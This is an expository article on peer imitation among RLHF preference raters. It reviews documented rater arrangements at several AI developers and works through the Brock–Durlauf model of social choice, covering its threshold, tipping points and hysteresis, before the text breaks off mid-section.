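# Peer imitation among RLHF raters and the Brock–Durlauf model of sudden shifts in preference labels

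## How human preference labels are made and why independence matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These people are called raters, though companies also call them labelers, annotators or contractors, and each judgement they record is a preference label. The usual statistics treat preference labels as independent, so that many labels from many raters reliably show what people prefer. If raters imitated their peers, their labels would no longer be independent, and the result would be less reliable. In an economic model of social influence named after William Brock and Steven Durlauf, people who imitate one another can settle into more than one stable pattern of choices and jump abruptly between them. Whether preference labels can do the same depends first on how raters make them and what developers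 do with them.

### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that it tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contained, including harmful ones. RLHF is the main technique for correcting this.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network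 that gives any answer a single score, meant to predict which answer raters would prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. These influenced the model so much that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

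A comparison can involve a simple factual question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human preference judgements, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the rater valued the name, the caution or the length.

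Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats this as one of the method's core intuitions.

### Where the fit assumes independence

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

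P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

When the two scores are equal, the model predicts that 50% of raters will prefer A. If A's score is higher by 0.4, the share is about 60%, and if it is higher by 2, the share is about 88%. Conversely, if 60% of raters prefer A, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference.

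Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The procedure adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the raters' choices. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the probability of the whole set of labels only if the labels are independent given the answers being compared. This assumption allows two raters to agree because A is plainly better, but not because one chose A after the other did and for that reason.

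Few developers state the assumption. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state its usual form, that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences, and remark that the field has relied on it "(unconsciously)". In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the broader view behind it: people have preferences, the task captures them, and combining raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Combining answers works when disagreement is mostly random error, because random errors cancel out.

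Suppose that 60% of people would prefer A, and that ten raters all choose it. The chance of this is 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) if they choose independently, but 60% if nine of them copy the first. A fit that assumes independence treats the labels as ten separate pieces of evidence in both cases, so it puts the score difference well above 0.4, the value that corresponds to a 60% preference.

Copying the first rater need not distort the average. Over many similar pairs, the first rater would choose A about 60% of the time and the rest would follow, so about 60% of all labels would still favour A. However, the developer would be far too sure about each pair. The average changes when raters lean towards whatever most of their colleagues choose. A 60% majority then attracts more support and might grow to 70% or 80%, and collecting more labels from the same group does not restore the original figure.

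Even the loss of certainty can be severe. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which 1,000 raters, in groups of 200, give one label each, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction for clustered data divides the number of labels by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. They use 0.1 only as an illustration, since the correlation among RLHF raters "has not been directly measured".

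Ouyang and colleagues found a different kind of dependence. Comparisons drawn from one rater's ranking of a set of answers were "very correlated within each labeling task". When they shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all comparisons from each prompt together solved the problem. The independence assumption can therefore fail in ordinary practice, and affect the reward model, even when no rater copies another.

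*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), which is mainly about AI systems that serve as judges, gives a more drastic result. It constructs a case in which every judge is right more often than not, but the votes are so strongly linked that the judges are sometimes wrong together. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as decisive evidence. Its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges are added, while the error rate of a method that accounts for the links shrinks towards zero.

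### Three places where an aggregate label can shift

An aggregate label is the share of raters, or of labels of one kind, that favours one side. The smallest aggregate comes from the votes on one pair of answers. When several raters judge the same pair, developers usually take the majority vote, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes, so one rater who follows another can reverse the result. But these groups are so small that it makes little sense to speak of a crowd tipping. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons. In the training data of *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on whether AI agents leak sensitive information, between two and six raters judged each prompt, 2.47 on average.

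Raters also need conventions for dilemmas that recur across thousands of pairs, such as whether a cautious refusal beats a helpful answer that carries some risk. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. That change could reverse the ranking of the same two answers. A convention could also spread from rater to rater without instruction, and it could shift the share of labels favouring refusals even if no two raters judged the same pairs. A crowd effect is far more plausible for a convention than for a single pair, because many raters make the same kind of choice many times.

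A whole batch of data can shift too. According to Lambert, vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and the buyer and vendor spend the early weeks largely on calibration. A developer can easily see that week four differs from week two, but finding the cause is harder because the prompts, raters, instructions and chatbot may all have changed.

### Imitation and common causes

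Imitation means that a rater's choice moves towards what the rater sees or believes other raters choose. Many raters can also shift at once without imitating each other, because of a common cause such as a new guideline, a harder set of prompts or a redesigned screen. If raters lost all knowledge of their colleagues' judgements, a shift sustained by imitation would fade, but one caused by a guideline would remain.

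Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk study a possible common cause, the strain of working under distressing conditions. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the aggregate moves by 3 points, even if the raters never communicate. They call this a "mean field" model, a term physicists also use for models of imitation, but the raters in this model don't respond to each other. Doubling the share of raters under strain only doubles the shift, so the model doesn't produce a sudden jump.

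A common cause can look like imitation. If raters receive a new guideline on Monday, their labels may change sharply that day even if nobody copies anyone else, so an abrupt change is poor evidence of imitation. High agreement is also weak evidence. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but independent raters would agree just as often if each had an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer in every pair.

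### Why a rater might imitate

The best reason for raters to copy others is that others may know better. *Working in Pairs* (2018) compared crowd workers who labelled images alone with workers who could talk to a partner. When they worked alone, the majority was wrong on about 20% of the images, and adding more workers did not help because most made the same mistakes. With discussion, the error rate fell to around 10%. Some of that gain may have come from workers sharing their reasons rather than imitating each other, but keeping them strictly apart would still have made these labels worse.

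Disagreement can also be uncomfortable in itself. *To Each Their Own* (2025), a study of how workers respond to information about their peers, separates cases where the information changes what workers believe from cases where it affects them directly, through social preferences or psychological costs. The study is about effort, but the same distinction applies to judgement. A rater who is confident that A is better may still choose B to avoid being the only one who disagrees, and that choice adds no information about the answers.

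Payment can also give raters a reason to conform. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) analyses a scheme in which workers earn a bonus when their answer matches the majority answer of the others. Workers can follow the crowd under this scheme without seeing its answers, by guessing what others will choose. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) points out that workers can agree perfectly, with no effort, by all giving the same answer every time. It proposes subtracting the agreement expected from blind answering. Raters can also be under pressure to agree with their employer. *Discipline and Label* (2024) describes how workers on annotation platforms try to guess what the people paying for the data want, and OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. When raters all try to satisfy the same employer, their labels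 have a common cause. The raters begin to imitate each other when they treat each other's answers as clues to what the employer wants.

How much rater independence matters depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles in which raters extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply independent evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, a rater who copies a colleague with a better grasp of the designers' rules may serve the designers well. In the second, copying weakens the evidence because the second opinion repeats the first. Copying is arguably most harmful in the third, because a representative sample that converges on one view no longer reflects the range of views in the population.

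### The question

In the Brock–Durlauf model, each person picks one of two options. *Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014) describes an option's appeal as having a private part, a social part that depends on what the person expects others to choose, and a random part. The question is whether preference labels follow this pattern, and whether raters imitate each other strongly enough for the same task to have several stable outcomes, with sudden jumps between them.

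No published study appears to have tested for peer imitation among RLHF raters. In the nearest work, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat raters who share conditions but do not follow each other, and the strongly linked votes that Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse come mostly from machines. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) models a similar process, in which agents with private preferences repeatedly revise their positions while observing their neighbours. The same three agents can settle on different answers depending on what each takes from the others. But these agents are AI models in training, and no rater in the paper observes another. Peer imitation is also hard to study because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers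 collected them.

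## What raters see of each other's judgements

Raters can imitate each other only if they know, or can guess, what their colleagues choose. In the best-documented projects, raters usually labelled on a screen that didn't show anyone else's choices, but many had a chat room, feedback on their disagreements with others, or both. The most detailed accounts come from papers OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022. Developers have disclosed much less since then, so these accounts may not describe how raters work today.

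### Chat rooms and shared tasks, 2020–2022

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the fullest account of what raters see. They trained a model at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts and released about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. New raters started with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, the raters learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It later dismissed the weakest performers, which gave the others a reason to learn what the researchers wanted.

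Most comparisons then went to a single rater. But 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show raters where they had disagreed with others. Raters could also "discuss difficult comparisons amongst themselves" in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. A rater would rarely have known a colleague's choice on a given pair, but could learn over the weeks how colleagues handled similar pairs, so a convention could spread. Stiennon and colleagues don't report how many comparisons the raters discussed, or whether a rater had to record a label before joining the discussion.

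Discussion may increase agreement substantially. When the researchers labelled some pairs themselves, they agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This was not a controlled experiment, and it involved researchers rather than raters. It is also unclear whether they persuaded each other or one of them simply gave way.

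Stiennon and colleagues also looked for "labeler drift", a gradual change in the criteria raters use. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred one kind to the other. This share stayed roughly constant. This is a rare check on whether an aggregate label moved over time among raters who could talk to each other, but it covered only one kind of comparison in one project. Raters could have changed their convention for some rarer kind of pair without affecting the share.

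For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, where an answer to one rater could reach the whole team. Members of a separate group, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with each other about 77% of the time, against about 73% for the main team. If screening had made the main team conform, one might expect its members to agree more than the second group did. The comparison is weak evidence about the chat room's effect, because Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether the second group used it too.

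Ouyang et al. (2022) divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The small gap suggests that the raters had similar standards, but it doesn't show where those standards came from. All five groups belonged to one team with the same instructions and the same chat room, so a convention that had spread through the entire team would also produce a small gap.

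Other OpenAI projects used similar methods. In *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, all raters completed about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also judged. The raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), researchers discussed tasks with raters on Slack and generally shared 5% of tasks between ten raters. They also checked raters' written answers by how often other raters found fault with them.

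For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them by agreement. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic also invited selected workers to a Slack channel to check that their pay was fair and let them report problems. Coyne describes the channel as a place to discuss hard cases, and objects that it mixed the designers' judgement into judgements that should have been the workers' own.

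In some of these projects, a few people supplied much of the data. Five of the 56 contractors in *WebGPT* provided about half of it, or roughly a tenth each. Suppose one of these five goes from preferring cautious answers half the time to preferring them 80% of the time. The share of all labels favouring caution would rise by about three percentage points, even if nobody else changed. At Anthropic, about 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data. When so few people supply so much of the data, the aggregate label can shift because a few prolific raters change their minds, whether or not they talk to each other.

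### What developers have disclosed since

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Some datasets released since 2022 come with partial accounts of how they were collected. The raters for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset on the safety of chatbot answers, were 70 full-time workers at a data-labelling company. The company passed the raters' questions to the researchers and discussed them with the researchers almost daily for part of the project. The researchers required 90% agreement before they accepted a batch. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

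The raters may have learned from each other during those months, but the researchers had also replaced broad standards with a series of yes-or-no questions, which they say helped a great deal. Clearer questions can influence all the raters in the same way without any imitation. The rise was also gradual.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest recent releases of human preference data, NVIDIA's set of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Each comparison required three to five "independent" raters, who each wrote a short justification. Scale AI, which managed most of these raters, runs moderated discussion channels as part of its worker support, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether raters may discuss tasks there. The raters may therefore have judged each pair separately but learned from each other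 how to judge such pairs.

The published labels also show more agreement than the raters did. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest together and dropped the rest. If five raters give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive ones the second, the procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, so a 3–2 majority becomes unanimous. Wang and colleagues also discarded comparisons where even the three closest ratings were far apart. They report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and attribute part of it to this filtering. Anyone looking for imitation in the filtered labels could mistake the effect of the filter for conformity.

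A difference between vendors is harder to interpret. Scale AI's raters often called one answer clearly better, while raters at Translated, which handled languages other than English, gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, "explicitly or implicitly", to give stronger judgements, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier. Either explanation would affect a vendor's raters in common without any imitation among them, but a habit that spread among one vendor's raters could produce the same pattern.

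NVIDIA at first released only the average of five raters' scores for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset. It later added the individual ratings, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Individual ratings matter for research on imitation because an average can't show whether the same raters' scores repeatedly moved together.

Leading AI companies disclose less about this, and meeting the usual demands for transparency would not change that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose their main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions they give to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. No indicator covers whether raters see or discuss each other's labels, so a company could get full marks without disclosing this.

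### Consensus meetings at Google's contractors

Press reports describe closer contact between raters than most technical papers do. In September 2025, The Guardian reported that a second rater judged some of the same work as the first, and that raters who disagreed held "consensus meetings". One worker described pressure to change answers. The Nation (2025) reported that workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor, supported Google engineers on projects including the Gemini chatbot, and quoted an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

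In a consensus meeting, a rater learns what a colleague chose on the same item and has to respond. This is more direct than a chat room, where raters may discuss only a few difficult cases. But the influence comes from one colleague rather than a group average, so the outcome may depend on who meets whom. Over many meetings, raters might also learn which answers tend to be kept and begin to give those answers before any discussion. That would bring them closer to following the group, although one worker's account can't show how often it happens.

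Google said that the ratings do not directly affect its models. If so, pressure to conform would distort Google's measurements of quality but would not affect a reward model. It could still influence a chatbot indirectly, for example if Google used the ratings to choose between versions of a model. The GlobalLogic account is therefore good evidence that some raters learn of each other's judgements, but weaker evidence that the resulting labels train a chatbot.

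Another group of contractors did AI training work for Uber, some of it on Google projects, and had regular meetings. Uber told two of them to work at least 70% of their hours during the Californian working day "to facilitate real-time collaboration and regular standup meetings", according to a news report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Raters could compare judgements in such meetings, but the requirement doesn't show that they did.

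### Reddit votes as preference labels

The clearest case of visible peer judgement is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which takes its preference labels from Reddit users' votes instead of hired raters. Each entry pairs a post from a community such as AskScience, Cooking or LegalAdvice with two replies that people wrote, and the votes determine which reply counts as preferred. Unlike most raters, Reddit users can often see a reply's score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes, before they vote. Researchers still use the data. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on it as well as on Anthropic's preference labels.

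In the dataset, a reply counts as preferred only if it was posted later than the other reply and still has the higher score. The dataset leaves out pairs in which the older reply has the higher score, because that reply had more time to collect votes and might have scored higher only for that reason.

This rule removes the advantage of being first, but not the effect of seeing the scores. Suppose one reply appears at noon and another ten minutes later. By 12:30, a few chance votes have given the later reply a score of 5 and the earlier one a score of 3. New readers see both scores, and Reddit's usual ordering tends to put the reply with more support higher on the page. If some readers upvote what is already popular, the scores might end at 200 and 40. The dataset would then record a preference for the later reply, even if readers who saw no scores would have split evenly. Experiments have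 confirmed that visible votes can influence later ones.

The moderators of each Reddit community can hide the scores of new comments for a set period of up to 24 hours. Voters during that period can still react to a comment's position on the page, which depends partly on earlier votes. Two labels in the dataset may therefore come from voters who had quite different information, depending on the community and on when they voted.

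A Reddit vote also differs from a rater's choice because a reader can upvote both replies, or vote on one without reading the other. The score doesn't show what share of readers preferred each reply, since 10 upvotes and no downvotes give the same score as 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes. The data show that labels can come from people who see each other's judgements, but don't directly provide the average choice that the Brock–Durlauf model uses.

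### How much each arrangement reveals

The arrangements fall into five types, and a project can use more than one. OpenAI's summarisation project, for example, combined single labels with discussion.

| Arrangement | What a rater can know of others' judgements | Documented example | How imitation could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind single label | Nothing about this pair | Most comparisons in OpenAI's summarisation project (2020) | The rater guesses what others would choose |
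| Blind multiple labels | Nothing about this pair, although others also judge it | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | The rater guesses what others would choose |
| Discussion | The views of colleagues who speak up, often about similar pairs | The chat room in OpenAI's summarisation project (2020) | A convention spreads from one pair to the next |
| Review of an earlier label | One colleague's judgement of the same item | Consensus meetings at Google's contractors (reported in 2025) | One of the two gives way |
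| Visible tally | The running score from everyone who has voted | Stanford Human Preferences | Each voter responds to the total so far |

A visible tally comes closest to showing people the average choice used in the Brock–Durlauf model, but the only documented example involves Reddit users. Hired raters have to infer the average from chat messages, feedback on their disagreements or meetings with individual colleagues. They may get it wrong, particularly if confident raters write most of the messages. The model could still apply, because it depends on what people expect others to choose, but that expectation would be harder to measure.

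### When raters should confer

This doesn't mean that developers should keep raters apart. Coyne doesn't argue for letting them confer, but the distinction between raters who extend the designers' judgement, those who supply evidence and those who hold authority helps show when conferring would be useful.

The case for discussion is strongest when raters extend the designers' judgement, which is how Coyne interprets InstructGPT, because one ruling in a chat room can correct many of them at once. In an earlier summarisation project without close contact between researchers and raters, the raters thought highly of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked more closely with their raters, and also began to collect labels in large batches. On one set of comparisons, their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often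 than the researchers agreed with each other. Since the researchers made both changes together, this agreement can't be attributed to discussion alone.

Conferring may also be cheaper than the alternatives. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, but this required three times as many labels. But raters who talk among themselves may settle on a convention the designers never intended, and researchers would need to keep labelling some pairs themselves to notice it.

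If raters supply evidence about facts, conferring can correct errors. A rater who knows the correct dose of a medicine can save several colleagues from the same mistake. But conferring also makes their judgements less independent. Coyne justifies majority votes on factual questions with an argument that goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. If each judge is right more often than not, a large majority is very likely to be right, but the standard form of the argument assumes that the judges decide independently. A developer could get both independent judgements and corrected ones by asking raters to record a label, discuss it, and then record a second label.

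Other questions are about what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Disagreement is then part of the answer, so if raters talk until they agree, the developer loses the information it wanted. Coyne advises developers not to judge these labels by how well raters agree with each other or with an answer key from the designers.

Raters with authority are a more difficult case. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and also mentions juries. Members of both normally deliberate before they vote, so a representative group of raters might reasonably do so too. Its members could change their minds because of a good argument and still count as representatives. But Coyne argues that designers suppress the independence on which raters' authority depends when they select raters who agree with them, train raters on worked examples or overrule them. OpenAI's early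 projects relied heavily on this kind of selection and training.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. A developer could let raters confer about tone, which it can reasonably decide according to its own preferences, and keep them apart when they judge offensiveness. This is difficult when a whole project shares one chat room, because habits raters pick up while discussing tone may affect how they judge everything else.

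## The Brock–Durlauf model and its sudden jumps

In the Brock–Durlauf model, a habit that starts with a few people can fade or spread, depending on how strongly people respond to each other. When the response is weak, imitation only exaggerates what people already prefer. Sudden jumps become possible only when the strength of the response exceeds a threshold.

Brock and Durlauf published the model in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). It combines two older lines of research, discrete choice theory and the study of crowds. Economists use discrete choice theory to explain decisions such as whether to drive or take the bus, but *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) describes its neglect of imitation as a key limitation. In *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007) trace the study of crowds to Thomas Schelling, who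 borrowed the idea of a critical mass from physics in the 1970s, and to Hans Föllmer, who applied a physical model of magnets to an economy. In the 1990s, Brock and Lawrence Blume worked out how such models relate to game theory.

The central equation is older still, and physicists know it from the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others. *Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) works out the model's properties in detail, and the mathematical results also hold for people who follow the Brock–Durlauf rule.

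### From one person's choice to the average

Suppose the employees of a large company choose each day between working at the office and at home, and they like to be where their colleagues are. Let ω = +1 stand for the office and ω = −1 for home, and let m be the average of ω across all employees. If 60% of employees come in, m is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, the share who come in is (1 + m)/2.

Each employee compares the utility of the two options, which has three parts:

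V(ω) = hω + Jωmᵉ + ε(ω).

The first part is the private preference. The office is worth h and home is worth −h to someone who ignores everyone else, so h is half the difference between them. The second part is social, where mᵉ is the average choice the employee expects and J, the imitation parameter, measures how much that expectation matters. If J is positive and the employee expects most colleagues to come in, the office gains value and home loses the same amount. The third part, ε(ω), covers everything else that affects the choice that day, such as a cold or a delivery. The employee knows it, but an observer can treat it as random.

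The office is the better option if 2h + 2Jmᵉ outweighs the random difference between the two options. Brock and Durlauf assume that this difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. The chance of choosing the office is then

P(ω = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(h + Jmᵉ))).

β is the choice sharpness. When β is close to zero, people choose almost as if they were tossing a coin, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the option with the higher utility. Without imitation (J = 0), the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2βh. The percentage of employees who choose the office in this case is the private share. If βh is 0.1, for example, the private share is about 55%.

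Brock and Durlauf also consider a version in which people dislike standing out. The social part is then −(J/2)(ω − mᵉ)², a penalty that grows with the distance between a person's choice and the expected average. Since ω² is always 1, this expands to

−(J/2)(ω − mᵉ)² = Jωmᵉ − (J/2)(1 + (mᵉ)²).

The last term is the same for both options, so it can't affect which one is better. The two versions therefore produce identical choices, although people's overall satisfaction differs. An observer who sees only choices can't tell whether people enjoy agreement or fear disapproval.

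So far, mᵉ could be any belief. Brock and Durlauf close the model by requiring that people's expectations turn out to be right. Everyone expects the same average, and when everyone acts on it, that average results. In a large group, random differences between individuals nearly cancel out, so the average choice is close to P(ω = +1) − P(ω = −1). This simplifies to the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The condition is therefore

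m = tanh(βh + βJm).

An average that satisfies this equation is an equilibrium. The equation contains β, h and J only as the products βh and βJ, so doubling J has the same effect as halving the randomness in people's choices and halving h to keep βh unchanged. The effect of imitation therefore depends on βJ, the imitation strength.

### Why the threshold is 1

Brock and Durlauf's first proposition is that at least one equilibrium always exists. We can see why on a graph with the expected average on the horizontal axis and the resulting average on the vertical axis, both running from −1 to +1. The two averages are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so every point where the S-shaped curve crosses it is an equilibrium. The curve starts above the bottom left corner and ends below the top right corner, so it must cross the diagonal at least once.

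The number of crossings depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose employees have no private preference (h = 0). The curve passes through the centre of the graph, where its slope is βJ, while the diagonal has a slope of 1. If βJ is 1 or less, the curve flattens away from the diagonal on both sides, and the only crossing is at the centre, where half the employees come in. If βJ is more than 1, the curve rises above the diagonal just to the right of the centre. But it can never exceed 1, so it must cross the diagonal again further out. By symmetry, there is another crossing on the left, which makes three in total.

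Suppose everyone expects 60% of colleagues to come in. If βJ is 0.8, about 58% do. The next day they expect 58%, 56% come in, and attendance drifts back to 50%. If βJ is 1.5, 65% come in on the first day, 71% on the second and 77% on the third, and attendance keeps rising until it settles at about 93%. If they had started by expecting 40%, it would have settled at 7%.

The threshold can also be stated in terms of the response slope, which is how many percentage points a person's chance of choosing an option rises for each one-point rise in the share of people they believe will choose it. The slope equals βJ when the person is equally likely to choose either option. It is lower when they favor one option, because someone who is already 95% likely to choose it has little room to respond. If the chance is p, the slope is 4βJp(1 − p). With βJ at 1.5, it falls from 1.5 at p = 50% to about 0.4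 at p = 93%. A group can have several equilibria only if the slope is greater than 1 somewhere.

Brock and Durlauf's second proposition covers the case where βJ is greater than 1. If people have no private preference, there are three equilibria, one positive, one negative and one at zero. If they do have one, there are still three equilibria as long as |βh| is below some limit, with one on the side people privately prefer and two on the opposite side. Above that limit, only the equilibrium on the preferred side remains.

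If people expect today's average to match yesterday's, the two outer equilibria are stable and the middle one is unstable. A small disturbance dies out where the curve is flatter than the diagonal, as at the outer equilibria, and grows where it is steeper, as at the middle one. The middle equilibrium separates expectations that lead to one stable outcome from those that lead to the other.

### Where the jump occurs

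The limit in the second proposition is the tipping point. Suppose most employees work at home and the office gradually becomes more attractive, perhaps because train fares fall. As h increases, the S-shaped curve shifts left. The lower stable equilibrium and the unstable one move towards each other, meet and disappear. When they meet, the curve touches the diagonal there without crossing it, which gives two conditions.

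The first is that the curve and the diagonal have the same slope. The slope of the curve at an equilibrium is βJ(1 − m²). Setting this equal to 1 gives the distance of the average choice from zero:

m* = √(1 − 1/(βJ)).

The second condition is that the point is still an equilibrium. Applying the inverse of tanh, written artanh, to both sides of the equilibrium equation gives artanh(m) = βh + βJm. Most employees are still at home, so m = −m*. Substituting this and rearranging gives the private preference at the tipping point:

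|βh| = βJm* − artanh(m*).

Kochmański and colleagues derive the same limit for the magnet. The absolute value appears because there is a matching tipping point in the other direction.

When βJ is 1.5, m* is √(1/3), or about 0.577, and the limit on |βh| is 0.866 − 0.658, or about 0.208, which corresponds to a private share of about 60%. Two stable outcomes therefore coexist while the private split is between about 40/60 and 60/40. If the private share rises past about 60% while most people are at home, attendance jumps from about 21% to 96%.

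The table compares this with a group whose βJ is 0.8. The third column shows a group as its private share slowly rises from 39% to 61%, and the fourth shows the same group as that share falls back. Every figure is the share of people who choose the office.

| Private share | βJ = 0.8 | βJ = 1.5, on the way up | βJ = 1.5, on the way down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 19% | 4% | 4% |
| 41% | 22% | 4% | 85% |
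| 45% | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| 55% | 70% | 10% | 95% |
| 59% | 78% | 15% | 96% |
| 61% | 81% | 96% | 96% |

With βJ at 0.8, imitation turns a private majority of 55% into one of about 70%, but the share never jumps. With βJ at 1.5, office attendance jumps from 15% to 96% when the private share rises from 59% to 61%. Just before the jump, about 85% of employees work at home even though 59% would choose the office if they ignored each other, so someone who looked only at their choices would get the majority preference wrong.

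The tipping point depends heavily on βJ. When βJ is 1.1, two outcomes coexist only while the private share is between about 49% and 51%, and crossing the upper limit moves attendance from 35% to 78%. When it is 2, the range is about 26% to 74%, and attendance jumps from 15% to 99%. Stronger imitation makes jumps larger, but private preferences must change much more to trigger one.

Near the tipping point, a small change has large effects because each person who switches leads others to switch. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, describes this as a chain reaction. The cascade dies out if each switch causes fewer than one further switch on average, and otherwise can spread through the whole population. Bouchaud uses a version of the model in which each person's private preference is fixed, but the same calculation works here, where the average number of further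 switches is βJ(1 − m²). With βJ at 1.5, this average is about 0.4 when attendance is 7%, about 0.8 at 15%, and exactly 1 at the tipping point.

### Why undoing the change doesn't undo the jump

Suppose the fare cut is reversed after the office has filled up, and the private share falls from 61% back to 55%. Attendance was 10% the last time the private share was 55%, but it is now 95%. Attendance stays high until the private share falls below about 40%, then drops from 79% to 4%. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* (Ostasiewicz, Tyc and colleagues) describes it as a loop, because the group passes through different states when a condition slowly changes than when it slowly changes back.

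Hysteresis would be strong evidence of imitation above the threshold, but only if conditions change slowly enough for the group to keep up. *Specific heat of the driven Curie-Weiss model* (2024) calculates that when the outside influence on a magnet swings back and forth, a loop appears even with the equivalent of βJ at 0.85, below the threshold, because the magnetization lags behind the influence. The loop widens as the swings get faster. A group of people who take time to adjust would produce a similar loop with only one equilibrium. That loop would close if conditions changed more slowly or the group had time to catch up, whereas a large group above the threshold could remain in the wrong state long after conditions stopped changing.

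### Gradual and sudden transitions

People who use this model often speak of a "phase transition", a term that covers two different things. *Chains of Mean Field Models* (Hassani, Macris and Urbanke, 2011) clearly distinguishes them for the magnet.

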